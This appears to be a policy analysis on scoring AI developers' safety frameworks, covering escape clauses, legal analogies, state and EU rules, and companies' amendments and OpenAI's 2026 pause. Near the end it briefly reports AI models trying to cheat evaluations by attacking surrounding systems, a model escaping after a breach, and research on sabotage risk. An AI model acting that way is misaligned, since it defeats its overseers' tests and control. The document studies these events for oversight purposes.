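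This is only an anecdote, but it supports both sides. A long table of separate indicators might never have reached the president, but once the ranking did, his government looked for the easiest way to raise it. The attention also tempted the index's producers. *From Doing Business to B-READY* (2025) reports that the World Bank closed the index in 2021 after an independent investigation found that Bank officials had manipulated the rankings in favour of powerful countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

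A simpler problem with tracking a total over time is that opposite changes cancel out. Suppose a developer weakens its safeguards, lowering that score from 0.8 to 0.6, and narrows its escape clause, raising that score from 0.2 to 0.4. With equal weights, the average stays the same, though the policy has changed a great deal. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy made changes in these two directions, and a reader would want to see both.

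### Four ways to publish the parts

Graders who don't want to publish a total have several alternatives. The table applies four of them to the two policies.

| Format | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for thresholds, safeguards, verification and exit | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Unscored comparison | Quotes the chief executive's power to waive any requirement | Quotes the emergency clause and its conditions |
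| Average of the three commitments, with an exit flag | 0.80, unrestricted exit | 0.50, no flag |
| Performance interval | 0 to 0.60 | 0.5 to 0.575 |

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend giving a framework a separate grade, from A to F, on each of seven criteria. Credibility and robustness concern whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company will follow it. Transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders can check these things. Graders consider 21 narrower indicators when assigning the grades.

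Graders still combine two to four indicators into one letter for each criterion, and a survey of experts would report their average grade on each. But Alaga and colleagues advise against an overall grade. They write that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else "would not be praiseworthy". If an A is worth five points and an F zero, that framework would average 3.6, which is closer to a B than to a C.

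In a footnote, they do suggest a possible formula for an overall grade:

score = (*w*₁ × effectiveness) × (*w*₂ × adherence) × (*w*₃ × assurance)

The three groups of criteria are effectiveness, adherence and assurance. As printed, the weights can't affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's score by the same number, *w*₁*w*₂*w*₃. To make adherence count for more, a grader would have to use the weights as exponents.

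Separate grades reveal a free exit only if one of them covers exits. None of the 21 indicators covers waivers, and the indicator on revisions gives a company credit for updating its framework regularly, whether or not it could use an update to drop a commitment. Policy A might lose marks for empowerment because its chief executive can overrule the safety staff, but it could do well on the other six criteria. A reader would learn less about its exit from those seven grades than from an average that included a grade for exits.

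METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compares companies' safety policies without grading them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which METR describes as "descriptive, not prescriptive", lists nine elements, records which of twelve companies' policies contain each, and quotes the relevant passages. Readers can judge the wording for themselves, which no score allows, but they have to spot the escape clauses themselves. Under the element "conditions for halting deployment", METR quotes other companies' promises not to deploy alongside a clause that lets OpenAI's leadership accept "any residual risks". METR also counts a provision for updating the policy as an element, and finds one in all twelve policies. The one in the coding company Magic's policy lets it raise its danger threshold over time with its board's approval.

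The grader can deal with this by averaging the commitments and printing a warning flag beside the score if the developer may escape them at will. The flag can also state which commitments the exit covers and whether that reading is disputed, as it is for OpenAI's leadership clause. This is an advantage over a veto, which requires the grader to settle the dispute before publishing anything. But the exit no longer lowers the score, so Policy A leads by 0.80 to 0.50, a much wider margin than under the four-part average. If someone repeats the scores without the flag, Policy A will look better than it did under that average.

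### Reading an interval

The performance interval, the compromise mentioned earlier, runs from the minimum (no compensation) to the weighted average (full compensation). Mazziotta and Pareto proposed the original version in *Composite Indices Construction* (2020). Their printed formula also divides the weighted average by the number of components. The weights already add up to one, so this extra division would give Policy B an upper end of 0.14, below its lower end of 0.5. It must be a slip, because their own results for Italy's regions leave out this division, as does the table above.

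Policy A's interval is 0.60 wide and Policy B's is 0.075 wide. The width measures how much a policy's score depends on letting strengths make up for weaknesses. Policy A's score depends on this entirely, while Policy B's hardly does.

Policy B's interval also lies inside Policy A's, so their order reverses somewhere between full compensation and none. Mazziotta and Pareto found the same pattern in two Italian regions. Liguria's well-being ranged from 92.4 to 100.6 and Valle d'Aosta's from 89.4 to 101.2, because Valle d'Aosta had a low life expectancy but a slightly better average. When two intervals don't overlap, as with Calabria and Sicily, the order stays the same however much compensation the grader allows.

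Intervals have limits too. They don't show which component is weak, so the version of Policy B without outside checks, at 0 to 0.45, looks much like Policy A. A narrow interval doesn't indicate quality either, since a policy that scores 0.1 on every component has an interval of width zero. And although a grader who publishes intervals avoids choosing an aggregation rule, the upper end still depends on the chosen weights. If the exit carries 40% of the weight, Policy A's interval shrinks to 0 to 0.48 and Policy B's becomes 0.5 to 0.62. The intervals then no longer overlap, and Policy B scores higher at every level of compensation.

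People who use intervals also tend to turn them back into rankings. Mazziotta and Pareto offer the midpoint as a compromise score, which would be 0.30 for Policy A and about 0.54 for Policy B. Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero consider it sound to rank by the upper end while also checking the interval's width, and they award one to three stars for balance. Under their method, Policy A would rank first with one star and Policy B second with three.

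### Readers who make their own total

The main objection to publishing only the separate grades is that readers will combine them anyway, probably by adding them up. Alaga and colleagues concede that readers might do this "intuitively", with equal weights, so they think an official way of combining the grades may be important. A reader who added the four scores would put Policy A narrowly first. A grader who withheld a total because no average could properly account for the escape clause would therefore leave readers with that same ranking.

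METR's comparison shows how easily this could happen. Counting the elements in its table gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 nine out of nine each. METR didn't publish that count and presumably wouldn't endorse it, but anyone can produce it in a minute. SaferAI graded how good such provisions were, and its highest-scoring company got only about a third of the marks.

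If a report leaves out a single overall score, other organisations may also supply one. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the World Health Organization developed the Joint External Evaluation, which assesses how well a country can find, stop and prevent disease threats. According to *Download All Country Data*, the Prevent Epidemics campaign combines key information from the evaluation into a "ReadyScore" from 0 to 100, with countries above 80 classed as better prepared. Mazziotta and Pareto admit that their intervals suit journalists less well, because journalists particularly like a ranking of the best and worst.

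Alaga and colleagues suggest that readers may add up separate scores, but none of this shows how often they do. Some publishers have resisted the pressure for a total. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, scores countries by category and not overall. It prints the uncertainty around each score and the range of ranks the country might hold. It argues that reformers can act on specific aspects of democracy more easily than on democracy in general. A regulator or a company's safety staff would have similar reasons to prefer separate scores.

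The objection is strong for readers who want a headline. One response is to let them choose the weights, as the OECD does on the website of its Better Life Index, which Ravallion praises. A reader who raised the weight on exits above 27% would see Policy B overtake Policy A and learn how fragile the ranking was. But if the website only averages scores, readers can't use it to express the view that a free exit cancels everything else.

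Another response is for the publisher to replace Policy A's score with a sentence stating that the chief executive may waive every requirement in secret, and to list Policy A apart from the policies with scores. This would stop readers from accidentally ranking Policy A above Policy B, because they can average letters and numbers but not a sentence. It would also be a veto in effect, and the publisher would have to defend it as one.

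## Whether an escape clause cancels a commitment in law

The case for a veto rests mainly on an idea from contract law, that a promise its author may cancel at will is not binding. Judges usually consider who controls the escape clause and how much of the promise it covers, as well as whether it exists. They sometimes void the whole promise and sometimes leave it in force with a narrower scope.

A safety framework isn't normally a contract. A developer makes promises to the public, which gives nothing in return and usually can't sue if the developer breaks them. A grader can therefore use court decisions about contracts only as analogies. New laws in California and elsewhere are more directly relevant because they require some developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

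### Promises that leave a choice

American judges often consult the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Section 77 covers promises that let the promisor choose between several ways of performing. Such a promise can support a contract if every alternative would have been worth bargaining for on its own, or if there is a substantial possibility that events will rule out the worthless alternatives before the promisor chooses. For example, a farmer's promise to deliver either wheat or barley can support a contract, but a promise to deliver wheat or nothing, as he prefers, is illusory.

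Policy A's developer is in the second farmer's position, because its chief executive can waive every commitment whatever happens. Policy B's developer can do so only if a defined emergency occurs and an outside body consents. Its promise is conditional, and conditions are ordinary in contracts.

According to *Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a treatise excerpt on Chest of Books, a promise is illusory only if the promisor's option is unlimited. For example, a seller can validly promise ten acres of a particular eighty while keeping the right to choose which ten. If a promisor with such a choice breaks the promise, the damages depend on the least valuable performance it could have chosen.

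A grader could borrow that rule. Suppose a developer promises safeguards worth 0.8 but may drop to safeguards worth 0.3 whenever it likes. It has committed only to 0.3, so its safeguards score 0.3. If it may drop to nothing, the score is 0, so the grader doesn't need a separate veto rule. This is stricter than discounting a promise by the chance of a waiver, because it gives no credit for the possibility that the developer will stay at the higher level.

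### Employers who may rewrite the rules

Powers to amend are harder to judge, because nearly every framework contains one. In a close parallel, some Texas employers require workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and promise to do the same, but keep the power to change the arbitration rules.

In November 1997, Halliburton told its employees that anyone who kept working after 1 January 1998 would be agreeing to binding arbitration. Later in 1998 it demoted James Myers, who sued for discrimination. When Halliburton asked for arbitration, Myers argued that its own promise to arbitrate was illusory because the company could modify or discontinue the arbitration programme.

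The Supreme Court of Texas rejected his argument, according to FindLaw's text of *In re Halliburton* (2002). Halliburton could not apply an amendment to a dispute it already knew about. It could end the programme only ten days after giving reasonable notice, and ending it would not affect disputes that had already arisen. The company therefore couldn't escape an arbitration by rewriting the rules. The protection was narrow, because the company could still drop arbitration for every future dispute.

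The gym chain 24 Hour Fitness had accepted no such limits. In its employee handbook, the company reserved the right to "revise, delete, and add to" the contents and promised only to announce any revisions through official written notices. John Carey, a former sales representative, brought a class action over unpaid overtime, and the company tried to send him to arbitration. In *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness, USA, Incorporated*, Judge Prado (2012), writing for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held that the arbitration agreement was illusory, so Carey wasn't bound by it.

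The company had argued that notice was enough, because an employee who disliked a change could quit. Prado disagreed, reasoning that even ten days' notice might let an employer avoid a claim already under way unless some provision protected such claims. The handbook didn't mention retroactive changes, and the court took this to mean that the company could make them. Prado compared the handbook with agreements from earlier cases under Texas law, which the table includes.

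| Case | Notice of changes | Protection for existing disputes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Halliburton* | 10 days before termination | Yes | Binding |
| *Odyssey Healthcare* | 14 days | Yes | Binding |
| *Morrison v. Amway* | Publication in company literature | No | Illusory |
| *Torres v. S.G.E. Management* | Notice or publication, with immediate effect | No | Illusory |
| *Weekley Homes v. Rao* | Notification of employees | No | Illusory |
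| *Carey v. 24 Hour Fitness* | Official written notice, no set period | No | Illusory |

All six employers or companies promised some form of notice, so notice alone can't explain why only two of the agreements were binding. Those two had both a fixed notice period and protection for existing disputes, and Prado considers the protection critical. Other states may be more lenient, and he accepts that notice may be enough under Louisiana law.

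A framework with Halliburton's protection would state that no amendment applies to a model the developer already knows has crossed a threshold. The developer could change its policy for future models but not the safeguards it already owed. None of the amendment powers described earlier has this limit. Anthropic's power passes the milder veto test, but on this point it seems closer to 24 Hour Fitness's handbook than to Halliburton's programme.

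The analogy is weaker in its consequences. Judges developed this line of cases to stop one party from holding another to a bargain that the first could escape, but nobody owes a developer anything in return for its safety framework. When the court found the arbitration agreement illusory, it freed Carey, and the company that had drafted the escape clause lost. Finding Policy A illusory would free only the developer. A grader can adopt the courts' reasoning and give a low score, but has no reason to treat the developer as released from what it published.

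### A government that judges its own promise

The strongest legal argument that one clause can void an entire commitment comes from a dispute over bonds. Between 1885 and 1909, Norway and two Norwegian banks issued bonds in France and elsewhere. France argued that the bonds promised repayment in gold value, and in 1955 it took Norway to the International Court of Justice on behalf of French bondholders.

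The court could hear the case only as far as both governments had accepted its jurisdiction. Each had done so in a declaration, but France had excluded matters "essentially within the national jurisdiction as understood by" its own government. France could therefore decide for itself which disputes its declaration covered. Norway's declaration had no such exclusion, but both governments had accepted jurisdiction on condition of reciprocity, so Norway could use France's exclusion against France.

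In *Case of Certain Norwegian Loans* (1957), the International Court of Justice found, by twelve votes to three, that it had no jurisdiction. It gave effect to the French reservation as written, "without prejudging the question" of its validity, because neither government had challenged it. The court never ruled on whether France had bound itself to anything.

Judge Lauterpacht (1957), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, agreed that the court couldn't hear the case but thought that France's acceptance had been void from the start. One reason was that the court's statute gives the court, not the parties, the power to settle disputes about jurisdiction. He also argued more generally that a government that alone decides how far it is bound "has undertaken no obligation" and that its declaration is a statement of political purpose.

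Lauterpacht considered several ways to save the promise, most of which have counterparts in the debate over safety frameworks. One was to argue that the reservation covered only domestic matters and left the rest of the promise intact. He replied that governments mostly act on their own territory and under their own laws, so a government could call almost any dispute domestic without obvious bad faith. A clause that looks limited can cover nearly everything if its author decides what falls within it. This concern also applies to the looser reading of OpenAI's leadership clause, because the people allowed to accept a residual risk also judge how large it is.

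Another defence was that France had to use its exit in good faith. Lauterpacht had endorsed this view in 1953, but he now abandoned it. He argued that a duty of good faith has legal content only if someone impartial can decide whether a government has broken it, and France had ruled that out. Public opinion and concern for reputation might be expected to restrain a government, but they did not place it under an obligation. His argument is the best reply to the claim that embarrassment binds Policy A's developer.

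Lauterpacht also had to explain an earlier case between France and the United States, which the court had heard although both governments had reservations of this kind. He pointed out that the United States had agreed to that case while denying that its declaration obliged it to. The court's jurisdiction therefore came from the United States' consent at the time, not from its earlier declaration. A developer that applies a safeguard because it is easy to apply, and would otherwise have waived it, is in much the same position.

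The last possibility was to strike out the words that made France its own judge and enforce the rest. Lauterpacht accepted that courts may remove an invalid condition unless it is essential to the undertaking. He thought this condition was essential because France wouldn't have accepted jurisdiction without it. India and South Africa had even cancelled earlier acceptances to add a similar clause. He concluded that the invalid reservation made the whole French acceptance invalid.

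Graders can likewise ask whether the developer would have made the promise without the escape clause. Anthropic now declines to commit unilaterally to its strictest recommendations, which suggests that the competitor footnote was essential to the older promises it qualified. Ignoring the footnote when scoring those promises would credit Anthropic with a commitment it probably never meant to make. OpenAI's leadership clause looks easier to separate from its commitments, because a much narrower power would stop the advisory group from stalling decisions.

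Lauterpacht's opinion is persuasive on a clause as wide as France's, but no other judge joined it, and the majority left the question open. He returned to the question two years later in his dissent in *Interhandel* (Lauterpacht, 1959), after the United States had invoked a similar reservation against Switzerland. Among more than 200 treaties for settling disputes from 1928 to 1948, he found perhaps six that let a party decide for itself whether a dispute was covered. AI safety frameworks, by contrast, normally let the company decide for itself whether an exit applies, so a grader who applied his reasoning strictly would again give nearly every company a 0.

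### Duties that the developer can't amend

Lauterpacht objected that only the promisor could judge whether it had kept its promise. Legislators have begun to let outsiders judge whether AI developers have kept theirs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers". The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

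California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires such a company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state attorney general enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to ZwillGen (2025).

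Suppose a developer has a single framework, which its chief executive may amend at any time without telling anyone. SB 53 changes the width of that exit in four steps:

1. On paper, the power has none of the four restrictions, so it scores 0 under the quarter-point coding rule and a veto applies.
2. Because the developer must comply with its published framework, it can't simply ignore a safeguard that has become inconvenient. It has to amend the text or find another exit in it.
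3. If the amendment is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
4. The power now comes with a notice requirement that the developer can't remove. Its score rises to 0.25, and the milder veto no longer applies.

This restriction is weak because the provision doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve an amendment, or delay the amendment until the public has seen it. A developer could delete a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

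SB 53 also sets no minimum level of protection. A developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A developer could apparently replace a promise to halt development with a statement that it will weigh risks case by case, as long as it published and justified the change. The law deliberately leaves developers this freedom. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a law that relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

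Waivers leave a larger gap, because a developer that uses a waiver already in its framework hasn't changed the text and can argue that it has complied with the framework. If Policy A were its developer's published framework under SB 53, the chief executive could probably still set aside a safeguard without triggering the 30-day duty. In California, a developer that wants to avoid attention may therefore find a broad waiver more useful than a power to amend.

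Two other duties might reveal such a waiver. The developer must summarise the steps it took to fulfil its framework when it deploys a new model, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance. These duties make it risky to lie about a waiver, but they don't prevent the waiver itself. The developer may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security if it describes what it removed and why.

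The penalty is also small for companies of this size. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an amendment to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, that may be too little to discourage escapes, since a developer under commercial pressure might decide the fine is worth paying. A public lawsuit by the attorney general would probably harm the developer more than the fine.

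The law's coverage is also limited. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so commitments about smaller harms needn't appear in the framework. SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's hacking incident, as Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. California may tighten its rules under a proposal that would also set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

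New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could not have removed that ban by amending their own safety policies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace much of it with disclosure duties closer to California's. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

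The European Union restricts amendments more tightly. Williams and Freund note that the Safety and Security Chapter of its Code of Practice adds detail to the relevant provisions of the AI Act. A company that signs this chapter agrees to keep its framework at least up to the state of the art and to log how and why it changes the text. It must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming it. The company also agrees to go ahead with a model only if the model's systemic risks are acceptable under criteria in its framework.

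These duties require the company to notify a regulator and to meet something like a minimum standard, although the company writes its own criteria. Deleting a safeguard is harder to defend when the whole framework has to match the state of the art. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the AI Act. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models.

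### Which document is the grader scoring?

A legal duty restricts an escape clause only in the document the duty applies to, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have more than one document. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, to meet its statutory obligations. OpenAI's equivalent, the Frontier Governance Framework, applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices beyond what current law requires.

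A promise can be easier to drop from a developer's voluntary policy than from its compliance document. Suppose a developer's promise to halt development appears only in its voluntary policy. If the developer deletes the promise, its compliance document stays the same, so it can argue that SB 53 doesn't require it to publish or justify the change. If the promise also appears in the compliance document, the developer must keep it or explain its removal.

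A regulator could contest that argument. SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy appears to fit that description. A company arguably can't exempt its strictest promises from the law by giving another document the official title. The ban on misleading statements also applies to statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so a company might break the law by displaying a voluntary promise that it no longer keeps. Because OpenAI's compliance document relies on the older framework for details of who decides on deployment, a change to those details might count as a material modification of both documents.

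Until a court or regulator settles these points, a grader should score each commitment with the exit that applies to it in the same document, because combining the best parts of different documents can seriously inflate the result. Suppose a voluntary policy scores 0.8 for safeguards and 0 for its exit, while a compliance document scores 0.4 for safeguards and 0.5 for its exit. If the grader multiplies the two values, the voluntary policy scores 0 and the compliance document scores 0.20. Combining the voluntary policy's safeguards with the compliance document's exit would give 0.40, twice the compliance document's score.

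### A test of conditions

An exit clause doesn't by itself void a promise in law. Halliburton, for example, could end its arbitration programme and was still bound. The outcome depends on the conditions attached to the exit, which can be bad enough to void the promise entirely, as they were for 24 Hour Fitness. The legal material therefore supports the form of the drafted veto test, which examines an exit's restrictions before failing a text, but it also suggests two changes.

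The test counts only restrictions in the text itself, so that developers get no credit for good habits they may drop. A company can't drop a statutory duty at will, so a grader measuring how firmly a company is bound should count the duty for as long as the law applies to that document. But SB 53 adds the same notice requirement for every company it covers, so counting it doesn't show how well each company drafted its own policy. Graders who compare drafting should publish the score both with and without the legal duties.

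The test also lifts the veto too easily, because any single restriction is enough. Prado's reasoning suggests that a notice requirement shouldn't count as a restriction if the developer can still rewrite what it already owes. Lauterpacht's reasoning suggests that a trigger does little to restrict the developer if the developer alone decides whether it has occurred. A stricter test would lift the veto only if existing duties survive the exit or someone outside the company can rule on the use of the clause.

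Policy B would pass the stricter test because its developer needs outside consent. OpenAI's adjustment clause would pass only if a court or regulator could check whether the company had met the conditions, which is doubtful while the clause is part of the voluntary framework. Anthropic's amendment power would fail as written because the company may change the safeguards for a model that has already crossed a threshold. It could pass if Anthropic added a sentence exempting such models from any amendment.

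## What companies have done with their exits

Legal tests concern what an exit would let a developer do, but supporters of averaging care more about what developers actually do, since an exit that nobody uses may deserve only a small deduction. The record covers only about three years. It includes several amendments that weakened commitments and one expensive episode of restraint, but no acknowledged waiver at Anthropic or OpenAI.

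| Date | Developer | What happened | Kind of event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Admitted four shortfalls and relaxed some of the requirements | Missed requirements, then amendment |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Added the competitor footnote | Amendment |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Added the clause on adjusting safeguards to a rival's conduct | Amendment |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed its security standard | Amendment |
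| August 2025 | xAI | Dropped a promise of outside tests of its safeguards | Amendment |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Allowed comparisons with competitors to justify deployment | Amendment |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removed its commitment to pause | Amendment |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training and slowed work on Astra | Restraint |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra Critical and released it with new safeguards | Compliance, as judged by OpenAI |

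Waivers may be missing from the record partly because outsiders can't easily see them. Anyone who keeps an old copy of a policy can spot an amendment, but executives can grant a waiver in a private meeting. Even amendments can escape notice. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, records that Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete model weights. The company had announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments as a class, but it didn't mention this one.

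### Missed deadlines and a narrower security standard

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had not fully met the letter of the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models appreciably less safe.

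Anthropic didn't use an escape clause when it missed these requirements. It reported the misses and then changed some of the requirements, for instance by extending the permitted interval between tests from three months to six. A three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But a score for exits doesn't measure this route, and a developer with the narrowest possible escape clause can still miss a requirement and loosen it afterwards.

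The amendment of 14 May 2025 mattered more. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect against a skilled employee acting alone. Anthropic described the revision in the change log and called it minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

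Anthropic may have learned while preparing for the launch that the old standard was unrealistic, or it may have lowered the standard to match the security it expected to have in time. The change log doesn't show which. Stelling and colleagues warn that such changes are particularly hard to interpret when they come close to a high-stakes deployment decision. A fixed notice period would have given outsiders a chance to ask about the insiders before the launch.

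### Why Anthropic amended its policy and didn't waive it

Nothing in Anthropic's public log, which runs to May 2026, suggests the company ever invoked its competitor footnote. Williams and Freund also treat it as an option the company didn't take. In their account, Anthropic had three choices by early 2026. It could keep the pause commitment and pause if its safeguards weren't ready, keep the commitment and use the footnote to go ahead anyway, or drop the commitment and explain why.

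The lack of a log entry is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not use the footnote, because it could hardly have met the footnote's conditions quietly. Use of another provision would have been harder to detect. *Silent Revision* quotes a provision that let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve "interim measures" that gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 standard but were "faster or simpler to implement". If they had overestimated that assurance, the result would have looked like ordinary compliance.

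Williams and Freund think the footnote would have created a bad incentive, because Anthropic would have wanted to show that its own model added little risk, even when that wasn't true, in order to use it. An amendment is also more convenient than a waiver for a company that expects to need relief repeatedly, because the company faces the awkward questions once instead of with every new model.

### The end of the pause commitment

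In 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety policy "implies that we commit to pause" training or delay deployment whenever its ability to build larger models outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. Version 3 of the policy removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic cited the collective action problem and also argued that a company that paused alone could lose its ability to do safety research, leaving less responsible developers in the lead.

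Anthropic's other main reason was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, also stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, and claimed that the highest security level on the scale Anthropic uses isn't currently possible.

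Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because a company that has promised to pause attracts far more scrutiny if it releases a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that admits unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead. They later accepted the change because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest account of a company's limits to a promise it won't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

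Critics say Anthropic withdrew a promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Williams and Freund report that some of them argue the commitment was stronger than the company now suggests. The dates give the critics some support. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and demoted the closest equivalent of that case to a recommendation for the industry.

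The timing doesn't prove the motive, because a comprehensive rewrite takes longer than two weeks and Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold. But the critics' suspicion is more reasonable because Anthropic concedes, in its argument about incentives, that burdensome consequences can distort a company's judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

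Anthropic's pause commitment lasted 29 months. Williams and Freund's reading that it was always conditional fits well from October 2024, when Anthropic added the competitor footnote. For the first 13 months, the only comparable exit was the narrow clause on extreme emergencies, and the commitment was much closer to the firm promise that many readers remember.

Graders can learn from either reading. If the footnote made the promise conditional, SaferAI's scheme gave the footnote too little weight. If the promise was firm until Anthropic deleted it, the scheme should have counted Anthropic's power to amend its policy.

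### Quieter changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

Both xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2025 while Stelling and colleagues were grading them, which allowed a direct comparison of the old and new texts. In February, xAI had committed to having external teams test its safeguards by attacking them. By August, it no longer committed to any outside testing and promised only that it "may also provide" qualified external teams with unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's new allowance for comparisons with competitors weakened its text less obviously, because it changed how the company could justify a decision but not its list of safeguards.

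Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic, which published extensive reasoning when it removed its pause commitment. They caution that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice, or may have learned that an earlier promise was badly designed. Under the new wording, xAI is no longer committed to outside tests of its safeguards, but the tests may have continued.

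### OpenAI's pause

When OpenAI faced its own difficult case, its written policy allowed it more freedom than Anthropic's did, because leadership had the final say and the policy included an adjustment clause. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and halted Astra work that did not meet the new controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that these steps followed the framework's rules.

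Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring used computing power equal to roughly 20% of the workload it covered, and OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

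OpenAI continued some Astra training and testing because it met the stricter security requirements. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development once a model reaches the Critical level, but in August the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it formally rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. By then, it had already written the safeguards that end the duty to halt.

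OpenAI had applied its strictest security requirements to Astra since early August because a Critical rating was possible. This suggests caution more than an attempt to avoid the duty by timing the designation. Still, a developer that decides when a model has crossed a threshold controls when its strictest commitments begin, even without an escape clause.

OpenAI based its judgement about release largely on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of cases and Astra in none. The company limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities and released it that month as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) calls Astra its most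 capable broadly deployed model.

OpenAI probably didn't invoke the adjustment clause, because the clause requires a public acknowledgement and the company's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention it. The same silence reveals almost nothing about whether leadership used its power to accept residual risk, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce when it does. It also doesn't show how much weight the company gave to rivals' models when it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. A notice requirement therefore lets outsiders draw conclusions from the absence of a notice, a benefit that the coding rule doesn't capture.

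It is also unclear how much of the restraint came from the framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically, but in its September post it described the two-week pause as a time to harden its training systems after that breach. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. Any company in that position would have had strong reasons to slow down, whatever its policy required. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's governance, called the incident the most significant test yet of the company's safety oversight.

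Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not announce a pause like OpenAI's and that the company said its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment six months earlier, but the comparison doesn't settle whether that made a difference. Anthropic might have made the same decision under the old policy if it believed its guardrails were good enough.

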